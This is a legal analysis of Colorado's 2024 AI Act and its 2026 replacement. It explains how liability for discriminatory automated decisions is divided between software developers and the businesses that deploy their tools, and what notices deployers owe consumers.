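# Legal risk for AI developers and deployers under Colorado's March 2026 proposal to rewrite its AI Act

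## Colorado's 2024 AI law and the March 2026 proposal to replace it

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state with a comprehensive law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans and medical care. That law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. Most of the new law came from a bill text that Governor Jared Polis's working group proposed in March 2026 (the March draft). Much of the delay came from the question of whether the company that built a tool or the company that used it should be liable when an automated decision discriminates.

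Suppose a furniture chain in Denver receives 900 applications for 30 warehouse jobs. It uses a program licensed from a software company to score each application from 0 to 100, and the hiring manager interviews the 60 applicants with the highest scores. The software company is the *developer*, the furniture chain is the *deployer*, and hiring is a *consequential decision*. Suppose also that the program gives applicants over fifty lower scores for reasons unrelated to warehouse work. The software company can see how the program weighs an application and the chain cannot, but the chain rejected the applicants and is the only company they dealt with.

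Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer. Amazon found that its recruiting tool had learned to prefer men and gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's". Governing's *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025) uses the case to illustrate the 2024 Act, under which Amazon would have been liable for the unintended bias if the tool had significantly influenced hiring. Amazon said its recruiters looked at the scores but never relied on them entirely. The harder disputes in Colorado concerned tools that one company sells to another.

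The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a developer as anyone doing business in the state who developed or substantially modified an AI system, and a deployer as anyone doing business there who used a "high-risk" system. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether a person got any of eight things, or on what terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. To be a substantial factor, the system's output had to assist the decision and be capable of altering the outcome.

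The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), keeps the developer and deployer roles but changes their scope. It removes legal services from the list of consequential decisions. It also counts as developers businesses that only sell or license a tool and makers of components meant for one. The draft replaces the "high-risk system" with "covered ADMT", automated decision-making technology that processes personal information and materially influences a consequential decision. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The 2024 Act required only that the output *could* alter the outcome. The furniture chain's scores meet either test because they determine who gets an interview.

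### How the 2024 Act placed risk

The 2024 Act's central duty required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered any unlawful difference in treatment or impact that resulted from the use of an AI system and disfavoured people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a tool that nobody meant to bias if the tool's effects were unlawful. Polis gave this as one of his reasons for thinking the law too burdensome.

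The developer's duty covered only risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system, while the deployer's duty had no such limit. If the furniture chain had chosen which employees to lay off using a program sold for ranking warehouse applicants, the software company could have argued that its duty did not cover layoffs, but the chain could not have.

Because reasonable care is a loose standard, the legislature added a presumption to help businesses know in advance whether they had met it. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a business had used reasonable care if it had complied with the act's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had adopted. The attorney general could rebut the presumption by showing that the business had been careless despite complying. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's suits, so a rejected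 applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would not have had to overcome it. The requirements were also mandatory, so a business that ignored them would break the law as well as lose the presumption.

The software company mostly had to produce documentation. It had to give the chain a statement of the program's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of the training data, an account of how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done about any it found, and enough information for the chain to do its own assessment. It also had to post on its website a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its testing showed that the program had probably discriminated, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the company had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

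The chain had more to do. It needed a risk-management policy and program, which had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It had to complete an impact assessment of the scoring program, repeat it at least once a year, and do it again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to set out:

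- the program's purpose, its inputs and its outputs
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it
- the measures of performance and the known limitations
- what the chain told applicants, and how it monitored the program in use

The chain had to keep these assessments for three years after it last used the program, and review the program every year for discrimination. It had to tell applicants about the program before it affected them, and give rejected applicants the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If the chain discovered that the program had discriminated, it had to report this to the attorney general within 90 days.

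Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement. To qualify, they had to use the tool as its developer intended, avoid training it on their own data, and make any comparable impact assessment from the developer available to consumers. Banks, insurers and some health-care providers had separate exemptions.

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). A business had a defence if it found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The act did not give rejected applicants a right to sue. It also had no formula for dividing damages between developer and deployer, because each answered to the state for its own conduct. The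 enacted text placed parallel duties on both, although StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law* describes it as placing blame solely on one party.

### The fight over liability in August 2025

Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 despite publicly stated reservations. That June he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, sent a letter setting out possible changes. According to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025), one was to regulate the developers of high-risk systems and reduce the burden on smaller businesses that use AI through other companies' software. Weiser was still arguing for this shift a year later. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he told legislators that the companies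 that create the products should do impact assessments, since many deployers were unprepared to do them.

State officials wanted to shift the burden towards developers but could not find a version of the law that everyone would accept. A 26-member task force, including four lawmakers, spent the second half of 2024 on the problem and reported more disagreement than agreement. Rodriguez introduced a bill to fix the law on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the session ended, and it died on the last day.

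Polis then added the subject to an August 2025 special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget shortfall. Legislators introduced four competing bills. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, cites an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists representing more than 100 companies and organisations on Rodriguez's bill alone. That bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), would have dropped the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments and relied on disclosure, much as the March draft later did. But it would also have made the developer and the deployer "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated.

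Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect all of their damages from any one defendant. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the furniture chain 80% at fault and the software company 20%. The applicant could collect the full $100,000 from the software company, which would then have to recover $80,000 from the chain and would bear that loss itself if the chain had gone bankrupt. This is a large advantage for the applicant, but it exposes a software company with a thousand customers to the risk that any of them can't pay its share of a judgment against them both.

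A narrow exception let a developer avoid liability if it could prove that the deployer had misused the system and that it had taken all reasonable steps, by contract or otherwise, to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to show either that it had neither intended the misuse nor been able to foresee it, or that its disclosures had specifically ruled it out. The amended text that came out of committee, which the Colorado General Assembly also published, kept the liability clause and this exception, and exempted developers who distribute their components on free and open terms. Simon writes that Rodriguez then removed the protections for developers during debate on the Senate floor, and that this made the exposure unacceptable to the industry. Governing gives a milder account, in which the bill imposes joint liability where deployers use a system as it was designed. That account fits the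 earlier text better.

The state also had a stake in the bill as a deployer. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the bill's official cost estimate, counted at least 19 state computer systems that the bill would cover and put the cost at $4.4 million or more in the first year. It also noted that the bill defined decision systems more broadly than the 2024 Act did, which could expose more developers and deployers to liability.

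On the night of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. By Monday morning the deal was collapsing, mainly over liability. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies. He told the Senate that business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together, "but big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had urged a no vote. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) quotes a Chamber statement warning of "higher legal risks for all businesses". The Chamber's president, Loren Furman, complained that a question this complex needed lawyers and more than a few days. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal fell short.

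Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored both the 2024 Act and the August bill, told Governing that smaller Colorado firms had said they could accept some liability for a faulty product, but that for the largest developers any liability was "a nonstarter". As she read it, existing state law already made deployers, not developers, responsible when a tool discriminates, so the largest developers gained nothing by compromising. Titone was not a neutral observer, but the outcome is consistent with her account. Rodriguez complained that the industry would rather go back to the 2024 Act, which it had attacked for fifteen months, than accept the compromise. If he was right, developers feared paying for their customers' violations more than they feared impact assessments and enforcement by the attorney general.

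Rodriguez tried to withdraw the liability clause, but it was too late to save the rest of the bill. On Monday he replaced the bill's entire text with a delay of the 2024 Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Titone took her name off it in protest. The House passed the delay on Tuesday and Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that had sat on the first task force, objected that people would remain unprotected against systems already in use.

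### The working group and its draft

Polis tried again with a different kind of committee, convened by a letter of 13 October 2025. It first met three days later. The Gazette reported 19 members and two more without a vote, while The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) reported 18. They represented AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups that had generally wanted stricter oversight. The users included hospitals and school districts. Furman was one of only five members who had also served on the first task force. The Colorado Technology Association, an industry body, also took part.

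This time the group included no lobbyists or lawmakers. Titone said legislators were deliberately left out because their presence would have triggered the state's open-meetings laws. The group met in private, and a professional facilitator ran the talks, as Furman had suggested a year earlier. Polis asked the group to reduce bias, avoid ambiguity and keep Colorado in line with national standards. He also asked members to consider enforcement together with the duties they placed on developers and deployers.

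Five months later, on 17 March 2026, Polis announced a unanimous agreement on a text to send to the legislature, though some of the group's members still hoped to amend it. In KUNC's public radio report *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), Titone said that there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes", and the Colorado Technology Association said it had voted to move the framework forward on the basis of "targeted revisions". Furman was pleased with the liability terms but expected further changes in the legislature.

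The March draft removes the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care and the associated presumption, along with the requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports to the attorney general. It keeps a shorter version of the documentation developers must give deployers. It also keeps the notice to the person affected, the explanation after an adverse decision, and the rights to correct wrong data and request human review, though human review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general remains the sole enforcer of these duties, but must now usually give a business 90 days to fix a violation before suing. The draft drops the August proposal to make each company liable for the entire harm. If a court finds discrimination under existing law, it divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative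 fault.

The draft is headed "Version: KILO" and dated only by month, so it may differ in places from what Polis released on 17 March. The two overlap closely. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), written on the day of the release, describes the same 90-day cure period, the same year-end deadline for the attorney general's rules and the same division by relative fault. Government Technology quotes two phrases from the framework that appear word for word in KILO. The one mismatch concerns contracts between developers and deployers. The Sum & Substance article says the framework leaves their terms enforceable, whereas KILO voids some indemnity clauses, the terms by which one company agrees to cover another's legal losses, and leaves other contract terms alone. The reporter may have simplified the provision, or the text may have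 been revised, and the difference matters to anyone drafting a vendor contract.

The legislature passed the bill within two weeks of its introduction. Rodriguez and Senator James Coleman introduced it in the Senate on 1 May 2026, with Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon as sponsors in the House. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it 34–1 on 7 May and the House passed an amended version 57–6 on 9 May. Final passage came on 12 May, when the Senate accepted the House's changes, again by 34–1. The 2024 Act had passed by much narrower margins, 41–22 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis signed the new act on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old one would have taken effect. Developers and deployers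 have until 1 January 2027 to prepare, and the attorney general has the same deadline for the rules on what a person must be told after an adverse decision.

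## How fault is divided when an automated decision discriminates

The new law gives no new right to sue to a rejected applicant who thinks an automated decision discriminated against her. She has to rely on existing Colorado laws, chiefly the state's main civil rights statute, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA). Section 6-1-1706.5 of the March draft sets out how a court should treat the developer and the deployer in such a suit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed, keeps the section as 6-1-1707 with small wording changes, a few of which could decide a case.

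### Whom existing law reaches

Subsection (1) of the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft lets a court hold a developer or deployer liable "for a violation of existing law" in an action alleging discrimination under state anti-discrimination laws. The claim must arise from a consequential decision that involved a covered ADMT. Liability therefore depends largely on what existing law forbids and whom it binds.

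CADA applies to employment, housing and public accommodations (businesses and other places that serve the public). Its housing rules cover mortgage lenders and real estate brokers as well as landlords, according to the Colorado Civil Rights Division's *Fiscal Year 2024 Colorado Civil Rights Annual Report*. A claim about a car loan or a hospital's services would probably have to be brought under the public accommodations rules or another state law.

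The employment rules mainly bind employers, employment agencies and labour organisations. A company that licenses scoring software is usually none of these, which fits Titone's view that state law already made deployers, not developers, responsible. But the Colorado Revised Statutes also forbid "any person, whether or not an employer" to aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce a discriminatory employment practice. hopb.co's *Colorado · State law* summarises a similar ban in housing.

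A software company would argue that it can't aid discrimination it knew nothing about. The applicant could answer with a 1988 Colorado Supreme Court decision, which held that the insurer Travelers had violated CADA by writing an employer's group policy that left out the costs of normal pregnancy, and that the violation required no intent to break the act. Travelers, like a software company, was a supplier and not the employer. But Travelers knew what its policy covered, while a vendor may not know that its program gives women lower scores, and a court could distinguish the cases on that ground. The job applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* raised the question under federal law by suing the maker of the screening software.

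The legislature made the developer's position less certain when it cut the words "for a violation of existing law" from subsection (1). With those words, a developer apparently had to violate CADA or a similar law itself before a court could make it pay. Without them, an applicant can argue that the section makes a developer liable whenever a deployer used its program as intended and the program materially influenced a discriminatory decision. The applicant could also cite subsection (7), which refers to damages "pursuant to this section", as evidence that the section itself creates liability.

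The developer would point out that both versions disclaim any new private right of action, and that the phrase "violation of existing law" remains in subsection (5). Commentators mostly side with the developer. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act allocates liability without creating an independent basis for private claims, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* reads the section as clarifying that existing law applies to both developers and deployers. That is probably right, but the deletion gives claimants an argument they would not have had under the March draft.

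### What a claimant can win

Much discrimination by software is unintended, as with Amazon's recruiting tool. A claim of *disparate impact* suits such cases because the claimant must show that a practice has unjustified unequal effects but need not prove intent. CADA's rules on employment remedies, in the *Job Protection and Civil Rights Enforcement Act of 2013* (Colorado Revised Statutes), recognise these claims but bar courts from awarding compensatory or punitive damages for a practice that is unlawful "solely because of its disparate impact".

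The remaining remedies are an order to hire or reinstate the claimant, back pay, front pay (compensation for future earnings) and other equitable relief. Back pay can start no earlier than two years before the claimant filed her charge with the state, and the court deducts whatever she earned, or could have earned with reasonable diligence, in the meantime. The statute requires the employer, employment agency or labour organisation responsible for the practice to provide the back pay, and does not list software vendors.

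In a typical case of unintended bias, a fault clause may have little to divide, because the employer owes the back pay and nobody owes damages. The employer could argue that the fault clause, as the later law, makes the vendor bear part of the back pay too, but neither version addresses this.

Intentional discrimination costs a defendant much more, because the claimant can recover compensatory damages for emotional pain and financial losses. She can also recover punitive damages if she proves malice or reckless indifference by clear and convincing evidence, unless the defendant made good-faith efforts to prevent discrimination. Both kinds of damages are available against any defendant that engaged in an intentional discriminatory practice, and the practices CADA forbids include aiding another company's discrimination.

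CADA caps the combined total of compensatory and punitive damages. It uses the federal limits, which rise to $300,000 per claimant for employers with more than 500 employees, and sets its own limits of $10,000 for employers with fewer than five employees and $25,000 for those with five to fourteen. The court may also order the losing defendant to pay the claimant's legal fees.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1239* (2025), which Polis signed on 22 May 2025, reorganised and expanded the rules on damages for certain discriminatory practices outside employment. Senator Mike Weissman, one of the bill's sponsors, said it aimed to give people with disabilities the same right to seek damages as other protected groups, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *Governor Signs Legislation to Strengthen the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act* (2025).

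### Relative fault and several liability

Subsection (2) requires the court to divide fault for the violation among deployers and developers according to their relative fault. Neither version defines relative fault or lists the facts relevant to it. A court would presumably ask who knew about the bias, who could have tested for it, who set the cut-off score and who could have overridden it.

The 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care would have given courts a standard for judging a company's conduct, and its required documents and assessments would have given companies evidence to present. The Future of Privacy Forum expects litigation to be less predictable without these. Goodwin expects developers and deployers to keep testing their systems anyway, so that they can prove they took care. Such proof would not by itself defeat a disparate-impact claim, which does not depend on carelessness. It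 could still reduce a company's share of the fault, and in a case of intentional discrimination it could help rule out punitive damages.

Under subsection (3), the section gives defendants no new way to assign part of the fault to the claimant. Subsection (4) deals with joint and several liability, the rule that lets a claimant collect full damages from any one defendant. The enacted section's heading includes "no joint and several liability", and Goodwin reports that the law "rules out" such liability.

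The operative text is weaker than the heading. It provides only that nothing in the section creates joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law". *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) is more exact, stating that joint and several liability "is not created". If CADA already allows a claimant to collect all her damages from her employer, subsection (4) does not change that.

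What a claimant can collect from each defendant depends on the type of liability as well as the division of fault. A state can adopt several liability, under which each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount from any defendant, and the shares matter only afterwards, when the defendant that paid seeks repayment from the others. Colorado's statute on such repayments, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 13-50.5-103* (2026), sets the shares according to the joint wrongdoers' "relative degrees of fault."

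Colorado's general statute on several liability, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, expressly limits what each defendant owes to its own percentage of fault. Neither version of the fault section contains such a sentence. The working group fairly clearly intended the same limit, because it headed its subsection (2) "Allocation of fault; several liability", but the legislature dropped that heading.

The general statute would fill the gap if it applied to discrimination claims. It covers actions for "a death or an injury to person or property" and divides "negligence or fault". It exempts only defendants who consciously conspire to commit a wrong.

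Colorado's courts have read "fault" broadly. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), an insurer had sent a customer with neck and back pain to a chiropractor, who assaulted her. Another customer had already accused him of sexual assault. The jury awarded her $40,000 in compensatory damages and put 60% of the fault on the chiropractor and 40% on the insurer, so the trial court cut the insurer's share to $16,000. She argued that a careless company should not owe less because the other wrongdoer had acted on purpose. Over three dissents, the court held that "fault" includes intentional acts. One dictionary definition it relied on was doing something the law forbids, which would seem to cover discrimination.

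In *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023), the Colorado Court of Appeals went further and applied the statute to environmental damage that the trial court had found indivisible, so each defendant still owed only its share.

Discrimination claims are statutory, but both cases concerned torts. *Non-Party Liability*, a chapter of a Colorado practice guide, calls it an "undecided question" whether a defendant that violates a statute, such as the state's consumer protection law, can use section 13-21-111.5 to shift part of the damages to someone else. The guide cites the public policy against relieving parties of responsibility for statutory violations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has described the section as dividing responsibility for "negligence and other tort claims". In that case, a magistrate judge recommended striking a defendant's attempt to blame others because only a breach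 of contract claim remained.

Both versions also preserve every "existing" right and remedy under CADA. An applicant could argue that if she could previously have collected her full damages from the employer, limiting her to 60% of them reduces an existing remedy. Several liability is still the more likely result, because Colorado has long opposed joint and several liability and the August bill collapsed over this issue, but a deployer's lawyer shouldn't treat the 60% as a ceiling.

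### An example with $300,000 in damages

Suppose the furniture chain's scoring program marks down women. The software company found this in its tests and sold the program anyway. The chain's hiring managers noticed the pattern and kept the program because they preferred men for warehouse work. Six women sue both companies under CADA for intentional discrimination, and each wins $50,000 in compensatory damages, for a total of $300,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the chain and 40% to the software company.

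| What happens | If each company owes only its share | If either company must pay the whole on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | Chain pays $180,000, software company $120,000 | Women collect $300,000 from either; the companies settle up 60/40 |
| The software company is insolvent | Chain pays $180,000; women lose $120,000 | Chain pays $300,000 and has a worthless claim for $120,000 |
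| The chain put the program to an unintended use, and the jury assigns it all the fault | Chain pays $300,000 | Chain pays $300,000 |
| The software company supplied no documentation, and the jury raises its share to 60% | Chain pays $120,000, software company $180,000 | Women collect $300,000 from either; the companies settle up 40/60 |

When both companies can pay, the choice of rule doesn't change what anyone ends up with. It matters when the software company is insolvent. Under several liability, each woman then loses the $20,000 of her $50,000 that the software company owes, whereas under joint and several liability the chain bears that loss. Many vendors of hiring software are young companies, and some will fail before a case reaches judgment.

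Where the general statute governs, jurors cannot be told what effect their division of fault among defendants will have, so they could assign 40% of the fault to a bankrupt company without realising that the women will never collect that share.

Settlements can have a similar effect. Suppose the women settle with the software company for $50,000 before trial. Under the general statute, the chain can still ask the jury to consider the software company's fault, as the insurer did in *Slack* after the customer had settled with the chiropractor. If the jury again splits fault 60/40, the chain pays $180,000 and the women receive $230,000 in total.

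If the women sue only the chain, the chain has 90 days from the start of the suit under the general statute, or longer if the court allows, to name the software company as partly at fault. If that statute does not apply, the chain can try to bring the software company into the case under the ordinary rules on joining parties, which both versions leave intact. The fault section has no procedure for a developer that is not a party to the suit.

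### When the deployer uses the tool for something else

Under subsection (5), a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and only if the tool materially influenced the decision that broke the law.

Suppose the software company built and sold its program for warehouse jobs, but the chain used the scores to choose store managers. If the company did not contemplate that use in its contracts, manuals, settings or advertising, it owes nothing under the section. The chain should then owe the full $300,000, because it chose to misuse the program. But the jury might still think the software company partly to blame, perhaps because its sales staff knew what customers were doing. Subsection (5) removes the company's liability, but subsection (2) still requires the court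 to divide fault. If the court assigned 40% of the fault to the company, the women would lose $120,000. A sensible court would avoid this by attributing the misuse to the chain, but it would have to do so without guidance from the section.

The list in subsection (5) is joined by "or", so any one item is enough to keep the developer liable. A licence that restricts the program to warehouse jobs will not protect a software company that advertises on its website that the program can "rank candidates for any retail role", because the company marketed the wider use. Nor will the licence help if the company's engineers set up the program for management jobs at the chain's request, because they configured it for that use. It is therefore harder than it first appears for a developer to avoid liability through a narrow contract.

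Neither version assigns the burden of proof, whereas the August 2025 bill made the developer prove that the deployer had misused its system. Under the March draft, a court may hold a developer liable "only to the extent that" the use was an intended one. This wording suggests that whoever wants the developer to pay must prove intended use. That could be difficult for a rejected applicant, who would have to get the contract and the manual from the companies during the suit.

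### If the vendor supplied no documentation

Suppose the software company supplied none of the required documents, such as the statement of intended uses, and the chain used the program for warehouse hiring, as intended. The software company remains liable, and the chain has a good argument for a smaller share because nobody warned it. The table assumes that the jury raises the software company's share to 60%, but the section does not set the size of that increase.

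The outcome is much less clear if the chain has also used the undocumented program for store managers. Subsection (6) preserves the deployer's liability for its "independent acts or omissions", including unintended uses of a tool, "provided that the developer of the covered ADMT complied with" its documentation duty. The legislature changed "provided that" to "if" and otherwise kept the condition. Here the software company did not comply, so subsection (6) does not preserve the chain's liability for the misuse. Subsection (5) excuses the software company from liability for unintended uses, with no condition about documentation. On a quick reading, the two subsections seem to excuse both companies.

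That can't be right, because subsection (6) only prevents other parts of the section from limiting the deployer's liability. A deployer does not gain an exemption merely because that safeguard fails to apply. The chain is liable under CADA for rejecting the women, and both versions leave CADA's remedies unchanged, so the condition would affect only the chain's share. The chain could argue that it would never have used the program for managers if it had received the required statement of intended uses, and that the misuse was therefore not an *independent* act. But if a court accepted this and reduced the chain's share, the software company's failure to send documents would leave the women with less money, because subsection (5) prevents them from recovering the difference from that company.

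Perhaps the drafters meant the condition to apply to the developer's protection, so that a developer that supplied no documentation would lose it. That would make sense as policy and match subsection (7), on indemnity clauses, where the same condition applies to an exception for developers. The August 2025 bill also made a developer's protection depend on its own conduct.

To reach this result, however, a court would have to read words from subsection (6) into subsection (5), even though the legislature left them where they were when it edited the sentence. The Colorado Supreme Court warned in *Slack* against creating exceptions that a statute's plain language does not suggest. Most likely, the chain would pay in full and the software company would pay nothing under the section, though the attorney general could still pursue the software company for the missing documents.

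Missing documentation may also hurt the software company because, without a statement of intended uses, it has little evidence that a particular use was unintended. The court will have to infer the company's intentions from its marketing and its contract. Some developers don't have to provide documentation, because the duty applies only to tools marketed, sold or set up for consequential decisions. The text also leaves open whether a developer with no duty has "complied" with it, which matters most to makers of general-purpose AI models.

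### Claims the section leaves alone

The fault section covers only suits under state anti-discrimination laws. The six women could also sue the chain under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, and a Colorado rule on dividing fault would not limit that claim. CADA bars them from recovering twice for the same injury, but they can choose which claim to pursue, and they have good reason to choose the federal one if they suspect the software company is about to fail.

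Both versions also leave product liability and consumer protection law unchanged. The section would not cover a claim that the software company misled customers by advertising its program as free of bias, or a claim that the program was a defective product. The protection for unintended uses would not apply to either claim. The Colorado Revised Statutes contain separate provisions on misuse and comparative fault for defective products.

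Under subsection (8), complying with the new law is no defence to a violation of any other law. The chain could give every required notice, and the software company could keep perfect documentation, and either could still be liable for discrimination. Under subsection (9), using an automated tool does not excuse a violation either, so the chain can't defend itself by saying that the program made the decision. It can still argue that the software company should bear part of the cost. Subsection (2) expressly provides for that division, though an applicant might object that it lets the chain use the program as a partial excuse.

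### What commentators said in March 2026

Most of the early commentary treated the fault section as a win for developers. The Sum & Substance reported that Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce welcomed it along with the bar on new private suits. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) presented relative fault as the answer to the developer liability concerns that had sunk the August bill. StateScoop called the change a "dilution of liability".

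All of this is fair compared with the August bill, but doubtful compared with the law already in force. If Titone was right that existing law reached only deployers, then a section stating that developers may also be liable increases developers' exposure and gives deployers someone to share liability with. The decision against Travelers suggests that she understated the risk vendors already faced. Even so, few vendors would have expected to become parties to a CADA suit, and the section makes it much easier for a deployer's lawyers to justify bringing them in.

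Joint and several liability was in the August 2025 bill, not the 2024 Act, but several accounts got this wrong. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* described the draft as dividing fault "rather than joint and several liability", and the firm's May follow-up, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, listed joint and several liability as a feature of the original law. A business that relied on the firm's comparison would wrongly think that the new law had removed an existing risk.

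The commentary also tended to overstate the developer's protection. The Sum & Substance wrote that the framework would "absolve developers of fault" for unintended uses, and Clark Hill wrote that developers would avoid fault for them. The text removes developers' liability for those uses but leaves the court to decide fault, which could matter in the store-manager case. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that a developer "isn't liable for a deployer's rogue activity". That is true if the activity is rogue, but a use that the developer advertised is not rogue just because the contract forbids it. The firm more accurately advised that developers' risk would depend on how they sell and market their products.

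A judge or jury has to estimate relative fault case by case, and the draft lists no factors for them to use. The claim that the draft favours "bright-line rules" is therefore true of some of the notice requirements, which set fixed deadlines, but not of how fault is divided.

Under the section, whether the deployer had used a system as advertised would matter under existing anti-discrimination laws. The section has no effect on consumer protection suits, although KUNC reported that the deployer's use would matter under those laws too.

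Clark Hill's statement that the framework would allow "no private right of action" could mislead a deployer more seriously. It is accurate for the new duties to give notices and keep records, which only the attorney general can enforce. But CADA already gives the women in the example a right to sue. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) also states that there is no private right of action, and does not discuss the fault section.

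Some supporters of a stricter bill thought CADA was not enough. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) records testimony in May that a private right of action was necessary. The legislature did not add one, so a person who never receives the required notice can't sue over the omission under the new law. Without the notice, she may never learn that a program scored her or which company made it.

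## What deployers owe consumers and how the attorney general enforces it

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general can sue a deployer under the 2026 Act over a missing notice or explanation, even if the decision was fair and did not discriminate against anyone.

Suppose a property manager in Pueblo licenses a program that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to pay rent. A nurse applies for an apartment. The property manager's records on her wrongly include two late payments by a former tenant of the same name, so the program gives her a 41. The leasing agent sees the score and turns her down on 4 March 2027.

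The Act sets out what the nurse can expect, and the attorney general's rules add the details. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that he adopted final rules on 19 November. The wording and numbering changed between versions, so the August details below are a guide to how the office reads the Act, and a deployer should check each one against the adopted text.

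### Notice before the decision

Before the program influences a decision, the property manager must give clear and conspicuous notice that it uses such a program, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the online application form, is enough if applicants can reasonably find it where they deal with the company. The notice does not have to be addressed to the nurse, explain how the program works, or offer her a way to avoid it.

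California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's and require more. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a California business must describe in advance how its tool works, how a person can opt out and how it will make decisions about people who opt out. But California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's law has no threshold and also covers nonprofits. The 2024 Act excused deployers with fewer than fifty employees from several duties, but under the 2026 Act a landlord with two employees must give the same notices as a national chain.

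### The explanation within 30 days

By 3 April the property manager must send the nurse a letter describing, in plain language, the decision and the program's role in it. The letter must also explain her rights to correction and review, and give her a simple way to request the program's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The property manager must provide these details only to the extent that the developer supplied the necessary information. For someone who suspects discrimination, the developer's name may be the most useful detail, because it identifies another company she could sue.

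The 2024 Act would have entitled the nurse to the principal reasons for the refusal. The Colorado General Assembly left reasons out of the 2026 Act's list, but the attorney general's office put them back in its draft rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require a deployer to state the principal reasons specifically, not just cite its internal standards. If a score was one of the reasons, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. The nurse's letter would have to tell her that she scored 41 and that the score was based on two late payments.

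The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* presents this rule as a clarification. A deployer could object that the rule creates a new duty, one that was in the old law and that the legislature chose not to re-enact. The attorney general's best answer is that the Act tells him to write rules on how deployers describe a tool's role, and that the nurse would learn very little from a description that gave no reason for the result.

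Under the August draft, a deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how its tool influenced a decision or how the tool used the person's data. If neither the property manager nor its vendor can explain a program, the manager breaks this rule every time the program contributes to a refusal, however accurate its scores are. The manager would therefore need to check that the program can be explained before signing the licence.

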